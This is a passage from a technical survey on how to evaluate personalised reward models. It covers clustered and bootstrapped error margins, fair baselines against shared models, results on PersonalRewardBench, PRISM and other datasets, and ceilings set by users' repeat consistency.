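Preference pairs are rarely independent. Four ranked responses give six pairs, which can turn out in only 24 ways, one for each possible ranking, rather than the 64 possible with six independent choices. The model's errors are also linked. If it badly overrates one response, it can get all three pairs containing that response wrong. Pairs from different conversations with the same user are related too, because a model that has misjudged the user's taste will tend to get that user's preferences wrong repeatedly.

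*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for such data, which treat related items as a group. With k pairs per user and a correlation of ρ between the results on any two of them, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

If ρ is 0, nothing changes, and if it is 1, each user counts as a single observation, however many pairs there are. For example, *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas written by language models, compares four proposals at a time, which makes 1,200 pairs in 200 groups. Treating each group as a unit made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider but didn't change the ranking of the models.

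The bootstrap estimates the margin without a formula for the correlation. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, applies it to users in this way:

1. Group the test results by user.
2. Draw as many users as the test contained, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the results of every user drawn.
3. Compute the score for this new sample.
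4. Repeat 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

Because each user's pairs stay together, the interval accounts for any dependence within a user, including shared conversations and shared responses. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) combines this type of interval with averaging over users. The interval is unreliable with very few users, because the sample may not represent how much people differ. The normal approximation behind the usual formulas is also inaccurate on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it below a few hundred items.

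#### What the margins on PersonalRewardBench cover

Ryan and colleagues report bootstrapped 95% margins of about 4 to 6 points on the Arena part and 1.2 to 1.8 on the PRISM part. They do not name the unit they resampled, but it appears to have been single judgements. The reward models' Arena scores all correspond to whole numbers of hits out of 284 (69.01% is 196 hits and 71.48% is 203), so they are pooled accuracies. For 69.01%, the formula for independent pairs gives a margin of 5.4 points, close to the reported 5.3.

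The language-model judges have smaller margins on the same test, about 4.1 points, which is what the formula gives for 568 independent judgements, twice the number of pairs. Some of the judges' scores also correspond to fractional numbers of pairs, such as 152.5 out of 284. Apparently each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the bootstrap treated the two verdicts as independent. But both verdicts concern the same choice by the same person, so the smaller margin overstates the precision.

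Resampling users would probably widen all these intervals. The 284 Arena pairs come from 89 test users, about three each. The PRISM margins imply roughly 3,000 pairs from 378 users, about eight each. If ρ were 0.1, the reward models' margins would grow from about 5.4 to 6.0 points on Arena and from 1.7 to 2.2 on PRISM. The correction is proportionally larger on PRISM because each user contributes more pairs. Many of those pairs come from the same few answers, so the real correlation may be higher than 0.1.

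Some published differences are tiny by comparison. On Arena, adding personas to the largest reward model raised its accuracy from 71.48% to 72.18%, which is two more correct pairs out of 284. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that such gains fall within the confidence intervals.

#### Comparing two models

Detecting a small improvement takes a lot of data. A test needs about 1,250 independent pairs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75% accuracy, according to the standard formula used by *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models.

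Testing both models on the same pairs reduces this number. Pairs that both models get right or both get wrong then have no effect on the difference, so the bootstrap should resample the difference between the models rather than each accuracy separately. Two of Kirin's classifiers scored 61.5% and 60.8% on the same 8,000 pairs, each with a margin of about 1.1 points. If the two results were independent, the margin for their difference would be about 1.5 points. The paired bootstrap gave an interval from −0.2 to 1.7 points, a margin of just under one point. For personalised models, the bootstrap should also keep the differences grouped by user.

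A "±" in a results table may measure variation between runs rather than between users. In *PerSPL* it is the spread over five runs with different random seeds, and the paper's bootstrap resamples those runs, not the users. Barreto and colleagues' error bars in their main experiments also cover five runs. A method can score nearly the same in every run and still do much better or worse on other people. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) resamples both runs and users in its main comparisons. However, its system learns from earlier users, and the paper acknowledges that resampling the finished results doesn't show what the system would have learned from different ones.

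### One test pair per user, or all of them

Rezk and colleagues' results on PRISM show how much the choice of test pairs can matter. They tested nine reward models on 139 new users. Their main results use one query pair per user because they also computed policy accuracy (the accuracy of the score used during generation), which took a lot of computation. An appendix gives the reward models' accuracy on all of the new users' test pairs. The table shows five of the nine models.

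| Reward model | One pair per user | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |

With one pair per user, no two pairs come from the same person, so the simple formula is reasonable. For the shared model it gives

1.96 · √(0.779 · 0.221 / 139) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 points either way, an interval from 71% to 85%. The accuracy on all pairs is 13.4 points lower, well outside it. If the model's true accuracy were 64.5%, a random sample of 139 pairs would give 77.9% or more less than once in a thousand times. All nine models scored lower on the full set, by 3 to 13 points. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they all took the test on the same 139 pairs, and an easy sample would have helped them all.

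Bad luck in sampling is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. The drop could also come from how the scores were averaged. One randomly chosen pair per user estimates the average accuracy across users, whereas pooling all pairs gives more weight to users with many pairs. If those users were harder to predict, the pooled score would be lower. The single pairs may also not have been chosen at random. If they mostly came from opening turns, where different language models answer and the answers differ more, they would have been easier to predict. Rezk and colleagues explain why they used one pair per user but not how they chose it, so the cause remains unknown.

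The conclusion that no personalised method beat the shared model holds on both sets, but the gaps between the methods change. PReF trails the shared model by 3.6 points with one pair per user and by 1.8 with all pairs, and its lead over PAL shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.2.

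## Separating knowledge of the user from knowledge of what most people like

A model can score highly just by predicting what most people like. To measure what a personalised model has learned about its users, researchers therefore have to compare it with models that have learned nothing about those users.

Suppose a population has two types of user, who agree on 80% of preference pairs and make opposite choices on the other 20%. Seven users in ten belong to the majority type. A perfect shared model gets the agreed pairs right and sides with the majority on the rest, so its average accuracy is

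0.8 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 0.94

Now take a perfect model of one user and use it to predict the choices of another user drawn at random. The two belong to the same type with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, which gives

0.8 + 0.2 · 0.58 = 0.916

| User being predicted | Shared model | Random other user's model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority type | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Minority type | 80% | 86% | 100% |
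| Average | 94% | 91.6% | 100% |

A new method that scored 93% here would beat another user's model but do worse than a shared model that ignores users altogether. Personalisation can raise the average by at most 6 points. A perfect personal model would add 20 points for each minority user and nothing for majority users.

Barreto and colleagues describe the difference between shared and personal models as a game. A player picks one of two responses, and then a randomly drawn user reveals which one they prefer. If 51% of users prefer the first response, the best strategy is always to pick it, which wins 51% of the rounds. A player who knows who the user is before picking can win every round, as long as users are consistent. If z(u) is the probability that user u prefers the first response, and E is the average over users, the best possible win rates are

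without knowing the user: max(E[z], 1 − E[z])

knowing the user: E[max(z, 1 − z)]

If all users lean towards the same option in a pair, the best achievable accuracy is the same with or without knowledge of the individual user, even if some users lean much more strongly than others. A personalised model can therefore improve accuracy only on pairs where users lean in opposite directions.

A high score may not even reflect general taste. Eldagla and colleagues describe a bug in LoRe's released code that wrote each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, but left the chosen response as ordinary text. A model could tell the two apart by the brackets, and accuracy was about 98%. It fell to about 59% once both responses had the same format. Testing each user with another user's model would have exposed the problem, because the brackets mark the rejected response for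 every user.

### Which models to compare

A personalised model should first beat a shared model that uses the same training pairs and the same underlying language model. If either differs, the personalised model may win for reasons unrelated to users. Model size alone can change accuracy by as much as personalisation often does. In *PEBS* (2026), a shared reward model with 7 billion parameters reached 64.0% accuracy on PRISM participants it had not been trained on, about three points higher than one with 0.5 billion.

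Researchers can also compare a personalised model with the same model without the user's profile (the past choices, persona or other information about the user). They can hide the profile at test time or train a second model without profiles, and the results can differ a lot. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on a different task, in which a model sorts news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user's history. Hiding the history at test time lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, but a model trained without histories was only 2.3 points worse than the one that had them. The 4.8-point drop is too large an estimate of how much the history helps, because the model had come to depend on it.

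Giving the model another user's profile tests whether it matters whose profile it is. In Romanova and colleagues' experiment, replacing a user's history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. Most of that drop occurred because the random history misled the model, as accuracy ended up 7.9 points below that of the model trained without any history. A random user's history also tends to cover different topics. The drop was only 3.6 points with a similar user's history, and 0.9 points with a history assembled from other users' articles to match the original's categories and wording. For users who were not in the training data, accuracy was only 0.65 points higher with their own history than with a similar user's (95% interval −1.1 to 2.2).

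The same problem can arise with preference pairs, since PRISM participants and Arena visitors choose their own subjects. If a model predicts the preferences of a user who asks about religion from the past choices of one who asks about software, its accuracy may fall even if the two have the same taste. A fairer test would use the past choices of someone who asks about similar things.

Testing with demographics can show whether a model has learned about the person or only about people of the same age, sex or country. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's o3 different kinds of information about PRISM participants and had it predict their choices on a 15% sample of the data.

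| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4% |
| The user's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographics | 63.3% |
| How much the user values fluency, factuality and so on | 63.6% |
| A persona that o3 inferred | 64.0% |
| The user's instructions for how a chatbot should answer | 64.2% |
| Persona, instructions and values together | 66.2% |

Because the judge and the pairs stay the same, this is a fairly clean test of what the information adds. Demographics add less than a point, and the best combination adds almost four. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be chance. Much of the information in the best combination also came from users stating what they wanted, which a model given only their choices would have to infer.

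Reversing the user's past choices, as in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, changes the apparent taste but leaves the topics alone. The paper proposes a method called P-TTT, which uses each past pair to adjust some of the reward model's weights:

W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with high scores, and η sets the size of the step. Reversing a choice swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which flips the sign of the adjustment. Reversing the past choices changed 78% of P-TTT's correct predictions, compared with 14% for models given those choices in their prompt. P-TTT also reached 75.4% accuracy on UF-P-2, where a single model shared by all users can do no better than chance.

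### When users disagree enough for personalisation to help

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets that differ widely in how much users disagree. For each dataset, they measured how often at least one user disagreed with the others and how often at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. They also measured each user's accuracy under majority vote, which is how often the most popular choice matched that user's own.

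| Dataset | Users | Any disagreement | At least 30% against the majority | Accuracy under majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS (simulated) | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR (human) | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

On TL;DR, the majority's choice matches most users' preferences most of the time. The figures somewhat overstate how well the majority predicts a user's choice, because the user's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five users judged every pair, the disagreement rates imply splits of 5–0 on 51% of pairs, 4–1 on 22% and 3–2 on 27%. Predicting each user's choice from the other four votes, counting ties as half right, would then be about 77% accurate.

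On P-SOUPS, the majority vote matches users' choices only 51–59% of the time, barely better than chance. Dong and colleagues attribute this to conflicting preferences or noise, but noise can't explain it. Six people choosing at random would each match their majority about 66% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it. Lower figures require users who systematically oppose one another, which is how P-SOUPS was designed.

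The methods, all built on Llama-2-7B, included a shared reward model, a separate model for each user, a single model with the user's ID in the prompt, P-RLHF, VPL and GPO. Another method gave a language model the user's three most relevant past choices. P-RLHF was the most accurate on all three datasets, up to 6% better than separate models, which came second.

The gains were larger where there was more room for personalisation, meaning a wider gap between the best accuracy a shared reward model can reach and the limit set by how consistent the user's own choices are. They were largest on P-SOUPS. On TL;DR, all the methods performed about equally well except the one that used three past choices, whose accuracy was close to chance on every dataset. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods differed by as much as 36%.

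A method may fail to personalise even when the data leave room for it. On P-SOUPS, neither GPO nor the model with user IDs improved with more training data. But GPO did best for new users on PersonalLLM, where 30 to 300 choices brought it close to the accuracy of separate models trained on full data. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the shared model.

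#### The minority user

One of the eight PersonalLLM users agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. If the other seven had each agreed 90% of the time, the average would still have been 83%, which would hide that the majority vote is wrong about one user two times out of three. For this user, the shared reward model failed, P-RLHF partly succeeded, and the separate model captured their preferences. P-RLHF had the highest average accuracy, so comparing averages would favour it even though the separate model works better for the user who most needs personalisation.

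#### Losses on safety and reasoning

Fine-tuning a reward model for one user may also make it worse at things that the user's held-out choices do not test. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned a copy for each user. They then tested the copies on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models that covers chat, reasoning and safety. On P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, the copies became much better at predicting users' choices, but their safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, neither their predictions nor their safety and reasoning scores changed much.

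Fine-tuning alone is probably not the cause, since the TL;DR models went through the same kind of fine-tuning. P-SOUPS users choose by level of expertise, amount of detail and style, so training on their choices does little to preserve a model's preference for safe or well-reasoned answers. Real users may care more about safety and reasoning, which would make the losses smaller.

### Splitting a model into a shared part and a personal part

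LoRe gives each user a single set of weights, which mixes what everybody likes with what only that user likes. Eldagla and colleagues developed reward basis decomposition to separate the two. It writes the weights as a shared part w̄ plus a personal deviation δ(u):

r(x, y, u) = Σₖ (w̄ₖ + δₖ(u)) · fₖ(x, y)

Setting every δ to zero turns the model into a shared one with the same components and training data. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the contribution of the personal part. Eldagla and colleagues also predicted each user's choices with a model fitted to that user, one to a randomly chosen other user, and one to everybody.

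The first test used 60 artificial users with known tastes. For 37% of the response pairs, at least two users made opposite choices. In one run, the model fitted to all users scored 52%, while the users' own models scored 91%. Averaged over four runs, a user's own model beat another user's by 40 points.

On human data, this advantage was about zero. Eldagla and colleagues used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. On Community Alignment, the decomposition beat a ready-made reward model by 3 points. Removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so the gain came from learning what participants liked in general.

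A shortage of choices is unlikely to be the only reason the personal part did not help. The 200 Community Alignment users had a median of 225 pairs each, and the personal part did not help even those with 250 or more. For 60 new users, fitting a personal part lowered accuracy compared with the shared part alone, by 1.2 points with five choices and by 0.5 points with 50, because the personal part mostly fits noise when there are so few choices.

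#### Could the method have missed real differences?

To check that the method could detect individual preferences, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial one to PRISM. They altered the numerical representations of the real responses so that one group of users consistently favoured a certain feature and another group disliked it. With 15 pairs per user, models of individual users reached 88% accuracy, compared with 57% for a single model of all users. The method can therefore detect a strong preference from roughly the amount of data PRISM provides.

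Real preferences may be weaker, and they rarely divide people into two opposite camps. They may also be hard to find in the method's representations, which come from a reward model trained without information about individual users. Barreto and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. They took a reward model trained on many simulated users' choices, with no record of who made each choice, and refitted only its last layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original. When the training data instead identified who made each choice, the model correctly predicted about 70% of new users' choices, given ten from each.

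Eldagla and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences. But the results show that a method with personal weights can beat a ready-made reward model on real users even when those weights contribute nothing.

#### Predicting choices without recovering the preference

A personal model that predicts well may still be wrong about what the user likes. Suppose the user who asked about the blue sky likes examples, but the model has inferred that she likes long answers. If the longer answers in the test are also the ones with examples, the model will predict her choices correctly. It would predict wrongly if she were choosing between a long answer without examples and a short one with them.

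Eldagla and colleagues therefore measured prediction and identification separately. They knew the artificial users' true preferences, so they could check whether each fitted preference was closer to the user's own true preference than to anyone else's. It was for roughly half of the users, which is well above chance and better than LoRe, but much less impressive than the method's prediction accuracy on artificial users.

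The shared part of preferences shows the same effect on human data. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a shared preference vector to each. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet the model fitted to the first half was only 0.2 points less accurate on the second half's held-out pairs than the model fitted to the second half, so pairwise accuracy barely distinguished two quite different descriptions of what these people like.

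### Results on PersonalRewardBench

Shared reward models do well on PersonalRewardBench, even though the benchmark leaves out many pairs with an obvious answer. The table compares the results of Ryan and colleagues with those of Zhang and colleagues, who repeated many of the same tests. All the methods use Llama-3.1-8B except PAL and VPL, which may use a different base model. All figures are percentages.

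| Method | Arena, Ryan and colleagues | Arena, Zhang and colleagues | PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | PRISM, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, no user information | 53.7 | 56.4 | 52.8 | 52.0 |
| Judge with demographics | – | – | 54.1 | 53.0 |
| Judge with past choices | 55.1 | 58.5 | 54.9 | 56.2 |
| GPO | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.1 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
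| PAL | 56.7 | 57.3 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Shared fine-tuned model | 68.3 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 63.3 |
| Shared fine-tuned model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 | 69.8 | 62.7 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | – | 72.7 | – | 65.3 |

Ryan and colleagues' shared models scored 68% to 71% on Arena and 62% to 64% on PRISM across three sizes of Llama. GPO, VPL and PAL scored at most 61% on Arena and 58% on PRISM.

But these methods had far less training data. The shared models don't need a user's past choices, so Ryan and colleagues could train them on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 examples from Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The filtered Arena data has 1,338 pairs in total and only 23 training users. Much of the gap may come from this difference in data, so the gap is weak evidence that information about the user is useless.

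Comparing the shared model with and without SynthesizeMe's personas is fairer, because both versions learn from the same choices. Adding the personas changed accuracy by −1.1 to +0.7 points on Arena and −1.2 to +0.5 on PRISM, well within the margins of error. But only 18% of the Arena training examples came with a persona, because most users had made too few choices for one, so the model had little opportunity to learn how to use them.

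The personas may also be too general. Before using the chatbots, PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from one. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each persona strongly matched its own participant's statement, and whether it strongly matched a random participant's. Personas written by the 70B model matched the right participant's statement 56% of the time and a random participant's about 47% of the time. Most of what makes a persona fit its user apparently fits many other people too.

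Including a participant's past choices in the prompt can help for a similar reason. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this raised the judge's accuracy on PRISM by 4 points. But those choices show what PRISM participants tend to like as well as what that participant likes, and the judge could benefit from both because it had no training on PRISM. Giving it another participant's choices on similar subjects would show how much of the gain is personal.

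#### P-GenRM

P-GenRM is the most accurate method in the table. It reads a user's past choices, writes a persona and a set of weighted criteria for the current prompt, and scores both responses against them. Zhang and colleagues trained it first on examples of such evaluations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for predicting the user's choice and for finding criteria that fit the user's stated preferences.

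It beat the shared model of the same size by 5.5 points on Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. These leads are about 2 and 2.4 times their standard errors, if the two models' errors are independent. Averaging 16 evaluations based on the user's own history with 8 based on similar users raised its accuracy to 75.9% on Arena and 68.1% on PRISM.

Part of P-GenRM's lead over the shared model may not come from knowledge of users. P-GenRM writes out its reasoning before it scores a response, and the shared model does not. Averaging 24 evaluations also reduces random errors, even if the evaluations use no information about the user. Testing a model with the same training and averaging but no user histories would separate these effects from personalisation.

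There is evidence that P-GenRM does use the user's history. When Zhang and colleagues based its evaluations only on similar users, accuracy dropped from 72.7% to 66.9% on Arena and from 65.3% to 57.7% on PRISM. The 57.7% is more than 5 points below the shared model, so other users' preferences probably misled P-GenRM, much as another user's history did in Romanova and colleagues' experiment. The drop shows that P-GenRM relies on the user's own history, but the size of the drop overstates how much that history improves on a good shared model.

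### Gains for real users on Arena and Reddit TL;DR

*PerSPL* compares its method with a shared model on human choices, using the same labelled pairs and the same fixed representation of the text. On Arena, its method led the shared model by 2.7 percentage points for known users and 2.9 for new ones. The test has only 571 pairs, so this lead is about 16 pairs. The method also learned from 3,166 unlabelled comparisons that the shared model did not use. Three other personalised methods with the same text representation (LoRe, GPO and MRM) scored within about a point of the shared model.

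The gains on TL;DR are larger. With 100 labelled examples per known user, the shared model scored 63.2% for known users and 64.3% for new ones. The paper's own method scored 69.5% and 69.7% even without the unlabelled data, and MRM, which trains a starting point that adapts quickly to each user, scored about 70% for both. Here the shared model had the same labelled data as the personalised ones, unlike in the comparison on PersonalRewardBench.

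The shared model may still be a weak baseline. Its accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points for known users, and on average it did slightly worse than the ready-made Skywork V2, which was not trained on TL;DR. Accuracy also depends heavily on how a model is trained. LoRe has the same scoring architecture as the paper's method and used the same labels, but scored 4 points lower for known users.

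A better shared model might also reach 70%. Among the five annotators whom Dong and colleagues studied, the votes of the other four would predict a person's choice about 77% of the time. *PerSPL* used a different selection of annotators, so the figure may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a model could gain several points on TL;DR without any information about the individual. Swapping the fitted weights between users would test this directly. If accuracy stayed near 70%, the method would mainly have learned what annotators have in common. If it fell back towards 64%, the gain would depend on what the method had learned about each user.

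## Finding the highest accuracy a user's own consistency allows

Even a perfect model of a user would get some of her choices wrong, because people don't always make the same choice twice. Suppose the user who asked why the sky is blue would pick the short answer eight times out of ten if she could judge the pair afresh each time. Predicting "short" every time would then give the highest possible accuracy, 80%. A model that scores 78% on pairs like this one has almost no room to improve. If the user always made the same choice, the maximum would be 100%, and a model scoring 78% could still improve by 22 percentage points.

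The ceiling also determines the room for personalisation, and Dong and colleagues found larger gains on datasets with more room. To estimate the ceiling, researchers need to know how often a user makes the same choice when shown the same pair again.

### Why agreement between people is the wrong ceiling

Researchers more often measure how much people agree with one another. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had 16 experts compare pairs of long research reports written by language models. Three experts judged each of the 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Lv and colleagues call this a "practical upper bound" for models trained on the experts' choices, and their best model reached 65.68% accuracy.

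This is the right kind of ceiling for a shared model, which must be wrong about someone whenever people disagree. But 71.4% is probably too low. It measures how often one expert agrees with another, while the test labels are majority votes of three experts. Majority votes are easier to predict. Suppose that in every pair, 82.7% of experts favoured the same report. Two random experts would then agree 71.4% of the time, but a model that always picked the favoured report would match the majority vote in 92% of pairs. The ceiling would be as low as 71.4% only if all experts agreed on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. Lv and colleagues conclude that ambiguous pairs cause most of the model's remaining errors, but the agreement figure doesn't establish this.

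A better method is to predict each person's choices from the choices of others. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter. Ten people judged each set of pairs. The researchers predicted each person's choices from the majority vote of the other nine, and the accuracy of these predictions is a lower bound on what an ideal shared model could achieve. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) also computes an upper bound, by including the participant's own judgements in the average that predicts them.

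A personalised model's accuracy is limited by repeat agreement, which is how often a user makes the same choice when shown the same pair again later. None of the figures above sets this limit, because a personalised model can be right about two users even when they always make opposite choices.

Some figures for "human consistency" include disagreement between people as well as each person's own inconsistency, so they do not measure how consistent a single user is. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), 20 graduate students judged pairs of answers in both orders, but a different student judged each order.

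### The three-day repeat test

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a repeat test. Participants compared two answers to each of their own questions, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. They could prefer either answer "much" or "slightly", or call the two about the same. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

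| First preference | Same answer preferred again | Repeat agreement | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | ±12.7 points |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | ±17.9 points |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | ±10.6 points |

The margins come from the formula for independent pairs, but the pairs come from only ten people, so the true margins are probably wider. If the results for any two pairs from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the overall margin would grow to 13.6 points. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a margin of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance, although it is in the expected direction.

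The overall figure also depends on the mix of pairs. Strong preferences made up 61% of the repeated pairs but only 43% of the preferences in the full dataset. With the full dataset's mix, repeat agreement would be about 65% instead of 68%. But participants who answered "about the same" the second time were apparently counted as having changed their choice. If they had been forced to choose, they would have picked their original answer about half the time. If 8 of the 24 changes were "about the same" answers, counting each as half an agreement would raise the figure from 68% to 73%.

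### From repeat agreement to a ceiling

For any pair, let p be the probability that the user picks the response she generally favours. Two independent judgements agree if she picks that response both times or the other one both times. The best possible model always predicts the favoured response. Averaged over pairs,

repeat agreement A = mean of p² + (1 − p)²

ceiling C = mean of max(p, 1 − p)

For the user who picks the short answer 80% of the time, repeat agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, but the highest accuracy a model can reach is 80%. Repeat agreement is lower because her choice can vary on both occasions, while the model's prediction stays the same.

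Repeat agreement alone doesn't determine the ceiling, because p may vary from pair to pair. To find the possible range, let s = |2p − 1|, which is 0 when the choice is a coin toss and 1 when it is certain. Then

A = (1 + mean of s²) / 2

C = (1 + mean of s) / 2

Since s lies between 0 and 1, s² is never larger than s, so C is at least A. The mean of s also can't exceed the square root of the mean of s². Together these give

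A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With 68% agreement, √(2A − 1) is 0.6, and the ceiling lies between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if the user has an 80% preference in every pair, and 68% if she is certain about 36% of the pairs and chooses at random in the other 64%. Allowing for the margin of error in the 68% agreement, the ceiling could be from about 57% to 88%.

If a shared model scored 64% on the same choices, the most that personalisation could add would be somewhere between 4 and 16 points, even if the 68% were exact. About 320 independent repeats would bring the margin of sampling error on A down to 5 points, but having people judge more pairs twice would not remove the range between A and the upper limit.

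A third judgement of each pair would not narrow that range, because the chance that all three agree depends on the same average of p(1 − p) as A does. A fourth would help, because the user would split two against two on 15% of pairs in the example where every preference is 80%, but on 24% in the example that mixes certain choices with random ones.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* treats repeat agreement as the ceiling. Its reward model scored 72.8% on pairs with strong preferences, which the paper describes as approaching the repeat agreement of 73.9%. By the formula, the ceiling is between 73.9% and about 85%. It could be higher still, because the researchers selected these pairs by how strongly people felt the first time, and those first choices may be more reliable than the choices made three days later. The model may therefore be close to its limit or more than 12 points below it.

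### When people remember their choices or change their minds

The derivation assumes that the two judgements are independent and that the user's taste stays the same. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it, agreement is too high. Someone who chose at random and then remembered every choice would agree with herself 100% of the time, but no model could have predicted her first choices better than chance.

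People may remember their choices less well than one would expect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 participants choose between two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the page asking for the explanation secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. This makes it more plausible that repeat judgments three days apart are nearly independent. It doesn't show that participants would have chosen differently a second time, because they never compared the two responses again.

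If a user's taste changes between the two sessions, repeat agreement understates how predictable her choices are. A user who always prefers short answers in January and long ones in June has a repeat agreement of 0% between those months, but her choices within each month are perfectly predictable. If the judgements are independent, the ceiling is still at least A, but the upper limit on it no longer holds.

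Users may also change a judgement to correct it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants frequently revised their ratings of a response's accuracy and relevance after acting on it. For example, a user might like a confident answer about fixing a tap, then rate it lower when the tap leaks again. Researchers then have to decide which of the two judgements the model should predict, and the highest achievable accuracy may differ between them.

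*DRACULA* (2026) asked eighteen users of an AI research assistant to choose again which actions they wanted it to take for four of their earlier requests. The sessions were five months apart to limit the effect of memory. The new selections predicted the old ones with an F1 of 0.672, and GPT-5 scored 0.664 using each user's history. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly predicted selections, so these results are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy.

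Users' agreement with their own earlier selections ranged from 0.434 to 0.945, though some of this spread may be chance because each user repeated only four requests. GPT-5 predicted less consistent users' original selections better than their own later selections did, but it did worse than the later selections of more consistent users. It therefore matched the average repeat score without reaching the limit for every user.

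### Other evidence on consistency

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 accidental repeats in PRISM, cases in which the same participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges with a chatbot. In 136 of them (20%), the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For the median participant the share was 56%, so participants with many pairs of similar ratings apparently lower the pooled figure considerably.

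In 44 of the 136 cases, the prompt, response and model were the same. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the participant probably had no real preference.

These 44 cases don't tell us how often people would make the same choice again. Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because the ratings differed, so the cases show that large changes happen but not how often. PRISM participants also rated several answers side by side, and the same greeting may deserve a higher rating next to worse answers. If someone rates every answer 20 points lower on another day, the preferred answer in each pair stays the same.

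*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found much more stable judgements. Eight people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale and saw some pairs again at least 12 items later, with the two responses in reverse order. They repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. But judging similarity is different from judging preference, and people can remember a rating more easily within the same session than after three days. A one-point change can also reverse a choice if the user only slightly preferred one response.

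### What happens when researchers drop slight preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on strong preferences, because people repeated their slight preferences less often. This leaves 291 of the 821 usable judgements and excludes 382 slight preferences and 148 ties.

If strong preferences are more repeatable, dropping weak ones makes the labels more reliable, so a model's errors are more likely to be real. It also makes the test easier, as dropping near-ties does, and less typical. The reward model's 72.8% applies only to pairs where the user has a strong preference, and nobody knows which pairs those are until the user has judged them.

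The pairs that remain after filtering for consistent choices are also likely to contain more obvious differences. *Compare without Despair* (Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta, 2024) had people compare five pairs of summaries of each news article, all from the same two language models. People picked the same model only 46% of the time, and were more consistent when the two models' summaries were easier to tell apart. The summaries changed from pair to pair, so the study did not measure whether people make the same choice when shown the same pair again, but it suggests that the filter would remove many comparisons between similar texts.

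Slight preferences can still be evidence of a user's taste. A user who picks the shorter answer 60% of the time agrees with herself on only 52% of repeats, barely better than chance. Yet over 100 pairs she would pick the shorter answer about 60 times, and a model that had learned this could reach 60% accuracy. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction between a weak preference, such as choosing one response in 75% of contexts, and no preference at all. An evaluator can tell the two apart from many pairs that test the same taste, but not from a single repeat of one pair.

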